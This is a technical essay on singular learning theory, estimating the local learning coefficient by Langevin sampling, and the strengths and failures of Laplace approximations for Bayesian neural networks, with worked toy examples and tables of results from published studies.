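Let β = 1/T be the inverse temperature. With a flat prior, the tempered posterior near a minimum is proportional to exp(−nβL). Suppose the minimum value of L is 0, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights with loss below ε. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, where λ is called the local learning coefficient, then the normalising constant Z = ∫ exp(−nβL) dθ is proportional to (nβ)^(−λ). Differentiating −log Z with respect to nβ gives the expected excess loss, λ/(nβ).

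For w², the region with loss below ε has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. For w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is ¼. For u²v² on the square where |u| and |v| are at most 1, the region |uv| < √ε has area

V(ε) = ε^(1/2) · (4 + 2 log(1/ε)).

The exponent is again ½, but the area has an extra logarithmic factor. In general, V(ε) behaves like ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1), where the whole number m is the multiplicity. For u²v², m is 2, and for the other two losses it is 1.

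| Loss | Hessian at the origin | λ | Expected excess loss, in units of 1/(nβ) | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| w⁴ | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| u²v² | Zero matrix | ½ | Approaches ½ from below | 0 |

The approach to ½ in the last row is extremely slow. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, solved this case exactly with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation s on both weights. For large nβ, the expected excess loss in units of 1/(nβ) is close to

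½ − 1/(log(16nβs⁴) − 0.577).

With nβ = 10,000 and s = 2, this is 0.43. Raising it to 0.49 would take an nβ of about 10⁴¹.

In this limit, the surrogate never overestimates λ. Near any exact minimum, a smooth change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of squares, one for each non-zero eigenvalue, plus a remainder that depends on the other coordinates and has a zero Hessian. Each square contributes ½ to λ. The remainder cannot be negative, so it grows no faster than the fourth power of distance and contributes between 0 and ¼ for each zero eigenvalue. λ is therefore at least half the rank of the Hessian, which is the surrogate's value, and equals it in a smooth valley, where the remainder is zero.

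### What singular learning theory proves

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe Bayesian learning at degenerate minima. Its central result concerns the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the evidence. For a fixed network and a fixed source of data, as n goes to infinity,

−log p(data) = nL(θ*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded.

Here λ and m are properties of the population loss. If several minima have the same loss, the one with the smallest λ dominates. With a full-rank Hessian, λ is d/2 and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models. Murfet and colleagues argue that applying this criterion to neural networks is a mathematical error, because its derivation needs an invertible Hessian. For a million weights and 50,000 examples, the criterion's penalty of (d/2) log n is 5.4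 million, whereas a λ of 1,000 would give a penalty of about 10,800.

How much flat directions count against the Laplace approximation depends on the prior and the type of minimum. With a flat prior, a zero eigenvalue makes the determinant of nH zero, so the evidence estimate is infinite. With a Gaussian prior, the term ½ log det(nH + γI) stays finite and grows as half the Hessian's rank times log n. This rate is correct in a smooth valley but too slow at a point where valleys cross, and there the posterior never becomes Gaussian, however much data arrives. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) similarly accept that the Laplace formula is valid for what they call a very benign type of degeneracy, but not in general.

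These results concern the limit of infinite data for a network of fixed size. The theorem also requires an analytic loss, which kinks can prevent, and a bound on the variance of log-likelihood differences. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether real data satisfy the variance bound.

### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for most networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate it from the expected excess loss. They sample from a posterior that a Gaussian tether keeps near the trained weights:

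p_local(θ) ∝ exp(−nβL(θ) − ½ γ‖θ − θ*‖²)

The estimate of λ is nβ times the difference between the average loss of the sampled weights and the loss at θ*. It uses β = 1/log n because the average total loss is then nL(θ*) + λ log n to leading order, which matches the free energy.

The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights by

(η/2) · [−nβ∇L_batch(θ) − γ(θ − θ*)] + Gaussian noise of variance η per weight,

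where η is the step size and L_batch is the loss on a mini-batch. The gradient pulls the weights toward lower loss, the tether pulls them back toward θ*, and the noise spreads them out. Lau and colleagues recommend discarding the early steps and averaging only after the loss has stopped rising. They prove that the leading terms match for the tethered posterior, but only conjecture that its coefficient equals the true λ.

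The method was first tested on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no activation function between them. A formula by Miki Aoyagi gives the theoretical value for these networks, and the estimates followed it closely for networks with up to 100 million weights. In 80 training runs of a ReLU network with 1,863,690 weights on handwritten digits, the estimates were all on the order of 1,000, compared with a d/2 of about 932,000. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The true values for the last two networks are unknown, so the results are better evidence for comparisons between training runs than for the absolute numbers.

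### Half the effective dimension

The quadratic surrogate makes its own prediction for this estimate. If the gradient at θ* is zero, the surrogate turns the local posterior into the Laplace approximation with nβ in place of n. The expected rise in loss, ½ tr(HΣ), multiplied by nβ is then half the effective dimension:

predicted estimate = ½ ∑ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ).

As nβ grows, the prediction approaches half the rank of the Hessian.

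At realistic temperatures, the predicted estimate depends heavily on the tether strength γ, because a tether strong enough to hold the weights in place also keeps low-curvature directions from contributing much to the estimate. The million-weight Hessian from earlier sections has ten eigenvalues of 100 and the rest 0.001. All of them are positive, so λ is exactly 500,000. But with n = 50,000, the predicted estimate is about 411,000 for γ = 1, 22,000 for γ = 100 and 236 for γ = 10,000.

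A low estimate is therefore weak evidence of degeneracy. In the experiment on handwritten digits, Lau and colleagues used 60,000 examples and γ = 100, which makes nβ about 5,450. An exactly quadratic loss with a curvature of 0.00002 in each of the 1,863,690 directions would give an estimate of about 1,015, so such low values need not conflict with the volume exponent of d/2 that Scherlis and Belrose measured along random rays. The sampling run was also short. After its 400 steps with η = 0.00001, a weight with no effect on the loss would have reached only a third of its long-run variance under the tether.

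Comparing the sampled estimate with half the effective dimension would separate these explanations. Both calculations must use the same examples and the same values of β and γ. One can estimate the trace of H(nβH + γI)⁻¹ with random vectors, without computing all the eigenvalues. If the two results disagree and the sampler has converged, the quadratic approximation is wrong somewhere in the region the local posterior covers. Agreement is less conclusive, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in an average.

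Cai generalizes the surrogate's prediction to allow for a gradient at the trained weights, and uses it to explain how the gradient and the tether affect the estimate. The gradient can dominate the estimate. For an exactly linear loss with gradient g and tether strength γ, the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is negative. In five small networks Cai trained on handwritten digits, the estimate averaged −3,161 after one pass through the data and 373 after 100 passes. The simple form of the test, which assumes no gradient, is therefore fair only near the end of training.

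For deep linear networks, we can calculate the comparison by hand. Suppose a network has ten square matrices of width 100, each of rank 50, whose product also has rank 50. It has 100,000 weights, so d/2 is 50,000. At such a minimum, the Hessian of the population loss has rank 7,500, and with a weak tether the surrogate predicts 3,750. Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 4,437.5, so the surrogate is 15% too low and d/2 is about 11 times too high. If nine of the matrices are invertible and only one has rank 50, the minimum lies in a smooth valley, the Hessian has rank 10,000, and the surrogate's prediction of 5,000 is exact.

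### Samplers tested against known answers

Agreement to within 15% would be useful only if the sampler is more accurate than that. To check this, Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark that generates minima whose own λ is known exactly. They point out that Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with the smallest λ at any minimum of each network, which is only a lower bound for the minimum under test. In the ten-matrix example, the λ values of the two minima differ by about 13%, a gap that is easy to miss on the logarithmic axes of the original plot.

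They tested five samplers on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights. Each run took 50,000 steps and used only the last tenth. All five could reach an average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the runs with ordinary Langevin dynamics diverged at those step sizes. Two versions that adapt each weight's step size, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, worked over a wider range of step sizes and gave less scattered results.

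The errors also depended on the minimum. In networks with up to about 10,000 weights, ordinary Langevin dynamics was accurate at less degenerate minima but gave values that were too low at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive versions gave values that were too high at the less degenerate minima, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. A gap between a sampled estimate and half the effective dimension could therefore come from the sampler. The step size is also hard to choose for a real network, because there is no known correct value to tune against. With the RMSProp version, though, a step size that is too large is easy to notice because it produces huge estimates or numerical errors.

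Existing convergence proofs do not explain why these samplers work. They generally assume a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss can grow. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which breaks that limit whenever N is above 1. The samplers may succeed because they stay near their starting point. In the largest networks that Lau and colleagues tested, the step size was 2 × 10⁻⁸, so after 50,000 steps a weight with no effect on the loss would reach a variance of only 0.001. The tether to the starting point would have allowed a variance of 1, so the samples stayed local because of the length of the run rather than the tether.

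Deep linear networks also lack some forms of degeneracy. Their λ always equals half the codimension of the set of minima (the dimension of the weight space minus the dimension of that set). In other models λ can be smaller. For example, the loss w⁴ with a single weight w has one minimum, so the codimension is 1, but λ is ¼ instead of ½. Accuracy on the benchmark therefore does not guarantee accuracy at minima where λ is less than half the codimension.

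### Noise and the width of the tether

Cai studied a different estimate, (nβ)² times the variance of the loss across samples. This also approaches λ at low temperature, and it needs no reference loss at θ*. But the loss varies between mini-batches even when the weights are fixed, and this noise adds to the variance. Cai corrects for this by evaluating each sampled weight vector on many mini-batches, estimating the noise from the spread of the losses, and subtracting it. For u²v² at nβ = 10,000 with artificial noise, the exact value is 0.42. The uncorrected estimate was 6.68, and the corrected one was 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs.

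In the five networks trained on handwritten digits, noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance estimate after 40 passes through the data. Between passes 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, but the estimate with the noise removed rose from 180 to 228.

The corrected estimate still depends strongly on the width of the tether. At pass 100, Cai multiplied the standard width by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 and obtained estimates of 70, 228, 564 and 894. Because λ itself does not depend on the width, Cai describes the estimate as a diagnostic at a stated scale and does not identify it with λ.

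A quadratic loss with curvatures spread over many orders of magnitude could produce the same growth, because a wider tether lets more of the flatter directions contribute. It could also explain why the mean-based estimate was 373 and the variance-based one 228 at pass 100 and the standard width, although both should equal λ at low enough temperature. Under the surrogate with zero gradient, a direction that contributes s to the effective dimension adds s/2 to the mean-based estimate but only s²/2 to the variance-based one. Directions that the data only partly determine therefore lower the variance-based estimate relative to the mean-based one. The gap does not establish that the loss was quadratic, because any remaining slope and the sampler's errors also affect both estimates.

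### The dispute over exact singularities

Even a perfect sampler would not show whether the limit in singular learning theory describes networks trained on realistic amounts of data. Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts that the theorem is true but doubts that it applies to such networks. One reason is that even the slightest mismatch between the network and the data usually gives a flat direction some curvature, and the limit is then the ordinary one for a full-rank Hessian. Vaintrob also argues that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee the theory's prediction can be exponential in some power of the number of weights, but concedes that this argument is weak by itself because many systems behave far better than their worst case.

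Vaintrob gives two examples in which the prediction fails. One is a network that learns modular addition (addition on a clock face). Another theory, which treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from a common distribution, predicts this network's free energy well. In that theory, the leading term comes from all the neurons together, not from the region around any singular point.

The other example approximates a weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. Singular learning theory gives a special prediction if some singular values of the target matrix are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, the i-th singular value falls roughly as i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the 100th and 101st values differ by only 0.4%, so there is no clear gap between "zero" and "non-zero" values. Vaintrob reports that the predicted free energy is then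 wrong even in its leading behaviour, but leaves out most of the calculation.

The theory's proponents can answer part of the objection, because no change in the data removes symmetries of the architecture, such as the rescaling of ReLU units. Murfet and colleagues and Hitchcock and Hoogland base much of their case on these symmetries. Vaintrob acknowledges their effects but considers them small compared with the measured ones. The symmetries also mostly produce smooth valleys, where half the Hessian's rank gives the right λ. The disagreement that matters for the quadratic surrogate is therefore about crossings and fourth-power minima.

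There is some evidence of flat directions in trained networks. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) moves a trained network's weights along a direction the network seems to have stopped using, and measures how fast the Fisher information grows. In a fine-tuned vision transformer, the flat directions were symmetries. In a transformer block with the smooth activation GELU, a unit had effectively died. Theory predicts that the loss along such a direction grows as the fourth power of distance, and the measured power was 3.9. Very close to the trained weights, the Fisher information levelled off instead of continuing to fall. Shirodkar attributes this to a slight error in the direction, but a small remaining curvature would look similar.

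Such a curvature would make the theorem's prediction inaccurate without making the quadratic accurate. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.001w² has a Hessian of 0.002 at its minimum and a λ of ½. With no tether, the surrogate predicts an excess loss of ½ in units of 1/(nβ) at every temperature. The true value is 0.27 at nβ = 10,000, 0.37 at nβ = 1,000,000 and 0.49 at nβ = 100,000,000. The fourth-power term largely determines the posterior until nβ approaches a million, even though the minimum is not degenerate.

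## Averaging predictions over a Laplace posterior

Practitioners use the Laplace approximation mostly to make predictions. A Bayesian prediction for a new input x averages the network's output distribution over the exact posterior p:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | f(x, θ)) p(θ) dθ

The obvious way to average predictions over a Laplace posterior is to draw weights from it, run the network with each draw and average the outputs. In large networks, this average is often far worse than the trained network's own prediction, even on the training data.

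Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, measured how much this harms predictions on held-out images. They used a 44,000-weight network for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and a 270,000-weight network for CIFAR-10. The second pair of columns gives results for linearised Laplace, which uses the same Gaussian but replaces the network with a linear function of its weights.

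| Data | Sampled, accuracy | Sampled, cross-entropy | Linearised, accuracy | Linearised, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 3.81 | 92.6% | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.8% | 4.51 | 86.2% | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 1.00 | 86.3% | 0.61 |

On the first two datasets, the averaged samples did worse than uniform guessing, which has a cross-entropy of 2.30. Performance fell less on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues needed a large prior precision there to get meaningful samples.

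### Samples that leave a curved valley

Roy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-weight network, w₁·ReLU(w₂x). Suppose all 1,000 training examples have x = 1 and target 1, the loss is half the squared error, and training ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1. When w₂ is positive, the network outputs w₁w₂ at x = 1, so the minima lie along the valley w₁w₂ = 1 from the previous section. With the same prior (precision 1, centred at the trained weights), the Laplace approximation has a standard deviation of 1 along the valley's tangent and 0.02 across it.

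A sample one standard deviation along the tangent has weights of about 1.71 and 0.29. Their product is 0.5, so the sampled network does not fit a target that the trained network fits exactly. At two standard deviations, the output is 0 on one side and −1 on the other. Averaged over the whole Gaussian, the prediction at x = 1 is 0.56. Training on a million examples would not improve this average, because the data do not narrow the Gaussian along the tangent.

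The result also depends on where along the valley training stopped. The weights 2 and 0.5 give the same function as 1 and 1, but the valley bends less sharply at 2 and 0.5. A Laplace approximation and a prior both centred there give an average prediction of 0.77.

### Linearised Laplace step by step

Linearised Laplace starts from the trained weights θ* and the matrix J(x) of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.

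1. Compute the Gauss-Newton matrix G on the training data and form the covariance Σ = (nG + γI)⁻¹.

2. For a new input x, replace the network by f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*).

3. Average over the Gaussian. Because f_lin is linear in the weights, its output is Gaussian too, with mean f(x, θ*) and covariance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ.

4. For regression, add the variance of the observation noise. For classification, pass the Gaussian outputs through the softmax and average, either by sampling or with a closed-form approximation.

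In the two-weight example, f_lin at x = 1 is w₁ + w₂ − 1. Moving along the tangent raises one weight by as much as it lowers the other, so the prediction stays at 1. The standard deviation of the prediction is 0.03, which matches that under the exact posterior.

For a real network, the first step takes too much computation without further approximations, and many users apply the method to only part of the network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls last-layer variants the most practical. If no nonlinearity follows the last layer, the outputs are already linear in its weights, so every sample gives the same outputs with or without linearisation. Comparisons of the two methods on the last layer therefore cannot show the underfitting. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), for example, applies both of its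 baselines on CIFAR images to the last layer only.

Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, proved that restricting a Laplace approximation to any subset of the weights gives a predictive variance no larger than that of an idealised version of the full approximation. Fixing a weight at its trained value removes its own uncertainty and the uncertainty it adds to the weights correlated with it.

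### Why a further approximation helps

Linearising the network gives a cruder description of it but, oddly, better predictions. Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, trace the idea to MacKay in 1992. They credit later work by Khan, Immer and their colleagues with the justification that the Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact Hessian of the linearised network's loss.

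With squared error, the linearised network's posterior is exactly the Gaussian N(θ*, Σ). The linearised network's outputs are linear in the weights, so its total loss plus the Gaussian prior's penalty is quadratic. At θ*, this quadratic has Hessian nG + γI and the same gradient as the real network's penalised loss, which is zero after training. Passing samples from this posterior through the real network therefore combines the linearised network's posterior with a different model's predictions.

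The same mismatch appears outside neural networks. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) compares both kinds of prediction for a model that stores its weights as a product of smaller arrays. Linearised predictions were better on all four datasets.

In the two-weight example, every residual is zero, so the Gauss-Newton matrix G equals the full Hessian H. Using H would give the same Gaussian and the same average prediction of 0.56, so the Gauss-Newton approximation does not cause the poor samples.

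Roy and colleagues explain why the mismatch does so much harm. They split each sample's displacement from θ* into two parts, one in the kernel of G and one perpendicular to it. The kernel is the set of directions along which the outputs on the training inputs do not change to first order. A step of any length in the kernel therefore leaves the linearised network's outputs on the training data unchanged. The real network's outputs stay unchanged only for infinitesimal steps, and only the prior limits how far the Gaussian's samples move in these directions. In the earlier case of a million weights and 50,000 examples, the kernel has at least 950,000 dimensions, so at a prior precision of 10,000 the kernel part of a typical sample has a length of about 10, and curvature in the other directions does not shorten it.

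To test this, Roy and colleagues added training data while keeping the number of weights fixed, which shrinks the kernel. The underfitting became less severe, as they predicted. More data also narrows the Gaussian in the other directions, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the smaller kernel.

Linearisation does not fix every failure. Bergamin and colleagues show a logistic regression on two perfectly separable classes where the Laplace approximation gives substantial probability to poor classifiers. Linearising the model changes nothing because its output is already linear in its weights. The error comes from the cross-entropy, whose curvature at a confident fit poorly predicts its values elsewhere.

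### An accurate Gaussian for a different model

The quadratic surrogate is exact for a linear model that has the same outputs and first derivatives as the trained network at θ*, so the success of linearised Laplace is not evidence that the real network's loss is quadratic over the posterior. In regression, the linear model's mean prediction equals the trained network's prediction for any posterior covariance, so a low squared error does not test the posterior.

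A small change to the two-weight network shows where the linear model and the real one differ. Replacing w₂x with w₂ + x − 1 makes w₂ act as a bias. The output at the training input x = 1 stays the same, but at x = 2 it becomes w₁(w₂ + 1), which varies along the valley.

| Method | Mean at x = 1 | Standard deviation at x = 1 | Mean at x = 2 | Standard deviation at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.00 | 0.03 | 2.14 | 0.60 |
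| Laplace samples, real network | 0.56 | 0.57 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Linearised Laplace | 1.00 | 0.03 | 2.00 | 0.71 |

Linearised Laplace is clearly the better of the two approximations, but it still gives a probability of 8% to outputs below 1 at x = 2. The exact posterior gives these outputs almost no probability, because every network in the valley has a positive w₁. The errors of linearised Laplace appear away from the training data, where people most want to know how uncertain a network is.

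Very wide networks are close to linear in their weights, so the two models nearly coincide for them. Raha and colleagues write that, outside such limits, no general theory guarantees that a Laplace approximation represents the whole posterior. They recommend reading it as a local description of uncertainty around one trained solution.

### Bending the samples along the valley

Another remedy is to keep the real network and change where the samples land. Bergamin and colleagues proposed a Riemannian Laplace approximation in 2023. They draw a displacement δ from the usual Gaussian, but treat it as the initial velocity of a path that starts at θ*. With U for the total loss plus the prior's penalty, the path's acceleration at velocity v is

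−∇U · (vᵀ∇²U v) / (1 + ‖∇U‖²).

At θ* the gradient is zero, so the path starts in a straight line. When the path climbs the wall of a curved valley, the gradient points uphill and the acceleration turns the path back. The sample is the point the path reaches after one unit of time. In the two-weight example, a path that stayed close to the valley floor would end near the weights 1.87 and 0.53, where the output is 1, instead of at 1.71 and 0.29.

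Each sample requires solving a differential equation, which involves computing gradients and Hessian-vector products. To save time, Bergamin and colleagues compute these on a random batch of the data. They also found that the linearised version can keep samples too close to the trained network when it uses the full dataset, so they used a new batch for each sample to add variation. The predicted uncertainty then depends partly on the batch size, although the exact posterior does not.

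Roy and colleagues take many small random steps, recomputing G after each one so that the directions of movement follow the valley as it curves. Linearised Laplace corresponds to a single step of this process. Their preferred version, Laplace diffusion, moves only in directions that change the outputs on the training data. Its accuracy was 98.7% on MNIST, 90.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 90.5% on CIFAR-10, higher than that of linearised Laplace in each case. It was also better at separating MNIST digits from clothing pictures, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 for linearised Laplace and 0.50 for sampled Laplace.

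Some other entries in their results cannot be right as printed. The cross-entropy of 0.001 on Fashion-MNIST is impossible with an error rate of 9.4%, because each misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69. The accuracies are safer evidence. Laplace diffusion deliberately leaves out the kernel directions, although the exact posterior spreads along them. In the modified two-weight network, nearly all the uncertainty at x = 2 comes from such a direction.

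### A better Hessian makes little difference

Linearised Laplace also drops R, the part of the Hessian that contains the outputs' second derivatives. Jiménez, Ortega and colleagues (2026) restore part of it in *Improving the Linearized Laplace Approximation via Quadratic Approximations*. For each training example, they repeatedly multiply the output's gradient by that example's full second-derivative matrix. After ten rounds, they use the resulting vector in place of the gradient to build the covariance.

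They considered predicting with a quadratic expansion of the network as well, and rejected it. Its mean prediction is

f(x, θ*) + ½ tr(Σ∇²f(x, θ*)),

which no longer equals the trained network's output. In the two-weight example this formula gives 0.5 at x = 1, close to the 0.56 that the samples give. A more faithful expansion of the network thus brings the underfitting back, because the Gaussian still extends along the straight tangent. Jiménez and colleagues therefore predict with the linearised network and use the quadratic terms only for the covariance.

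Experiments on five small regression datasets compared the two covariances, each time holding out the points in the middle third of one input's values and training on the rest. The correction lowered the average negative log-likelihood (minus the log of the probability density given to the correct answer) on all five. It fell from 2.870 to 2.839 on a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, but by at most 0.0011 on the other four, far less than the reported uncertainty of the averages. The correction takes little computation, but these results suggest that the missing part of the Hessian is not what limits linearised Laplace on such problems.

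### Sampling along curved families of solutions

*Walking on the Fiber* (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, 2025) introduces MetricBNN, which samples weights without using the Hessian. The method starts several copies of the trained network and gives each a fixed random direction. It pushes each copy a short way in its direction, applies a few steps of gradient descent to bring the loss back down, and repeats. In a toy regression, ten copies took 100 pushes, with ten gradient steps after each push. An autoencoder then learns coordinates in which these winding paths are straight, so drawing a new set of weights takes a single evaluation.

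The table gives their test cross-entropy on images. For CIFAR-10 they computed the posterior over the last two layers only.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace samples, real network | 2.42 | 2.24 | 2.29 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.96 | 1.27 | 1.93 |
| Riemannian Laplace | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| Linearised Riemannian Laplace | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| MetricBNN | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
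| Ensemble of separately trained networks | 0.17 | 0.47 | 1.55 |

Following the valley clearly helps, since plain Laplace samples were about as good as uniform guessing on all three datasets. The sizes of the gaps between methods are less reliable. Linearised Laplace scored 0.96 on MNIST here but 0.31 in the experiments by Roy and colleagues, and Reichlin and colleagues acknowledge that Laplace methods are sensitive to the network's size and how well it is trained.

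Low cross-entropy does not show that MetricBNN samples from the posterior. The length and number of its pushes determine how far its samples spread, and it gives every point along a path the same probability. On three of the six smaller datasets, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had a higher cross-entropy than plain Laplace samples, even though it produces exact posterior samples if it runs for long enough. Either the Monte Carlo runs were too short or the exact posterior predicts badly on those problems. In both cases, ranking methods by cross-entropy does not show which is closest to the exact posterior.

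### Comparisons with long Monte Carlo runs

A direct check needs reliable samples from p. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to produce the best-known set for a realistic image classifier. This method treats the weights as the position of a particle that moves over the surface of the negative log posterior. For a 20-layer residual network on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, each sample took about 70,000 gradient computations on the full training set. They ran three chains on 512 specialised processors, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

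They then counted how often other methods predict the same label, and computed the total variation distance between the predicted class probabilities, averaged over test images. The first row compares one chain with the other two, which shows how much disagreement to expect from the reference itself.

| Method | Accuracy | Same label as the reference | Total variation distance | Same label, corrupted images |
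|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% |
| Best mini-batch sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% |
| Variational Gaussian | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% |

On ordinary test images, the predicted labels agree much better than the probabilities do, and agreement on both falls when the images are corrupted, for example by noise or blur. Izmailov and colleagues did not test a Laplace approximation. The closest method they tested is a variational Gaussian with an independent variance for each weight, fitted by optimisation. A linearised Laplace approximation keeps most of the trained network's labels, so its label agreement should be close to that network's.

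Izmailov and colleagues also plotted the posterior's density on the plane through three samples from the same chain and found three seemingly separate peaks. Since a chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, they infer that the samples lie in one connected region with a complicated shape that a single Gaussian would miss. However, the chains agreed well in their predictions but not in all their weights, so they had not explored the whole posterior.

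In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) compared a last-layer Laplace approximation with ten long sampling chains on four regression datasets, using networks with about 700 weights. On hourly bicycle rentals, the two methods predicted similar values, with typical errors of 0.252 for Laplace and 0.262 for sampling. They differed in the uncertainty around those values, and the average log-probability density given to the correct answers was much lower for Laplace, −1.05 against −0.06.

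The shape of the posterior may explain little of this gap. Laplace scored between −1.05 and −1.13 on all four datasets, although its typical error ranged from 0.065 to 0.48. A constant predicted standard deviation of 1.12 would reproduce all four scores to within about 0.01. That standard deviation is 17 times the typical error on the easiest dataset, so the assumed noise level is a possible cause.

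Kobialka and colleagues also trained a residual network with 76,106 weights on CIFAR-10. Laplace reached an accuracy of 78.5% and a cross-entropy of 1.67, against 82.7% and 0.51 for sampling. An ensemble without sampling reached 82.2% and 0.53. Laplace was again moderately less accurate than sampling, with much worse predicted probabilities. The sampler used mini-batches, so it is a less exact reference than full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

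### Why the individual weights can look Gaussian

Their study also found that in networks with many redundant units, the sampled distribution of each weight comes close to the prior. The Laplace approximation likewise gives flat directions the prior's variance, but this similarity in individual weights is only weak evidence that the approximation and the sampled posterior give similar predictions.

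Their simplest example is a linear network with M hidden units whose output is βx, where β = ∑ w₁ₘw₂ₘ. If the data fix β at 1 and each weight has a prior variance of 1, then under the posterior each weight has a variance close to 1, and the two weights of a unit have a covariance of 1/M. Samples from a Gaussian with exactly these means, variances and covariances give the correct average for β, but its standard deviation is about √M, which is 10 for a network with 100 hidden units.

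Under the posterior, β stays fixed because of a relation among all 200 weights that variances and covariances don't capture. In this example, even a Gaussian with exactly the posterior's mean and covariance would give useless predictions, so a more accurate Hessian could not improve them enough to be useful.

### Good calibration with a wrong posterior

Defenders of the Laplace approximation can reply that users need trustworthy probabilities and don't care about the weights. A classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. Results from Izmailov and colleagues support this reply by showing that a more faithful posterior isn't always more useful. Ensembles and the variational Gaussian were the best calibrated of their methods on CIFAR-10, although the variational Gaussian was further from the reference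 than any other method except the single network. The reference was underconfident, and on corrupted images it was also less accurate than the ensemble (70.9% against 77.0%).

However, a model can be well calibrated and still predict poorly, so calibration should be reported with cross-entropy or accuracy. A classifier that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish between them. In the image experiments by Reichlin and colleagues, plain Laplace samples had a calibration error of 4.8% on MNIST despite predicting about as well as uniform guessing, while linearised Laplace predicted much better but had a calibration error of 29.4%.

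Calibration may also come from tuning the prior precision γ after training. Bergamin and colleagues describe this as crucial in practice, though without theoretical justification. A larger γ keeps the samples closer to the trained weights. In the modified two-weight network, raising γ from 1 to 100 increases the average prediction of Laplace samples at x = 1 from 0.56 to 0.995, which removes the underfitting. But the standard deviation of the predictions at x = 2 falls to 0.08, compared with 0.60 for the exact posterior under the original prior. Roy and colleagues also report that a high prior precision reduces underfitting but shrinks the predicted uncertainty almost to zero.

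Choosing γ by the marginal likelihood, as MacKay did, is a legitimate way to select a prior, provided the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood is accurate and the network is retrained with the new value. Choosing γ on held-out data instead adjusts the width of the predictions to fit that data. Good calibration then shows only that changing one number was enough to correct the average width on data like the held-out set. The relative uncertainty of different inputs may still be wrong, which matters when it is used to choose what to measure next or which inputs to refer to a person.

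In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) also reduce the weight of the data. They keep only the steepest directions of G, adding more until the predicted intervals cover 90% of held-out observations. On a toy curve with 50 training points, the standard posterior needed 31 directions. With 1,000 points it needed 43, and passing the samples through the real network visibly distorted the mean prediction. Linearising the network removed this distortion, but even with 50 directions, the most they allowed, the nominal 95% intervals covered only about 40% of the held-out data. When they divided the log-likelihood by the number of examples, two directions were enough and the intervals looked sensible.

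That division is an extreme form of tempering, with a temperature of 1,000 in the larger experiment. The resulting distribution stays equally wide no matter how much data there is, so its coverage is no evidence about the Bayesian posterior. The test also favours this wide distribution, because Edeling and Coveney build the sampled intervals from the network's outputs without adding observation noise, then compare them with noisy observations. An exact posterior would narrow around the true curve as data accumulated, so its intervals would cover fewer and fewer of those observations.
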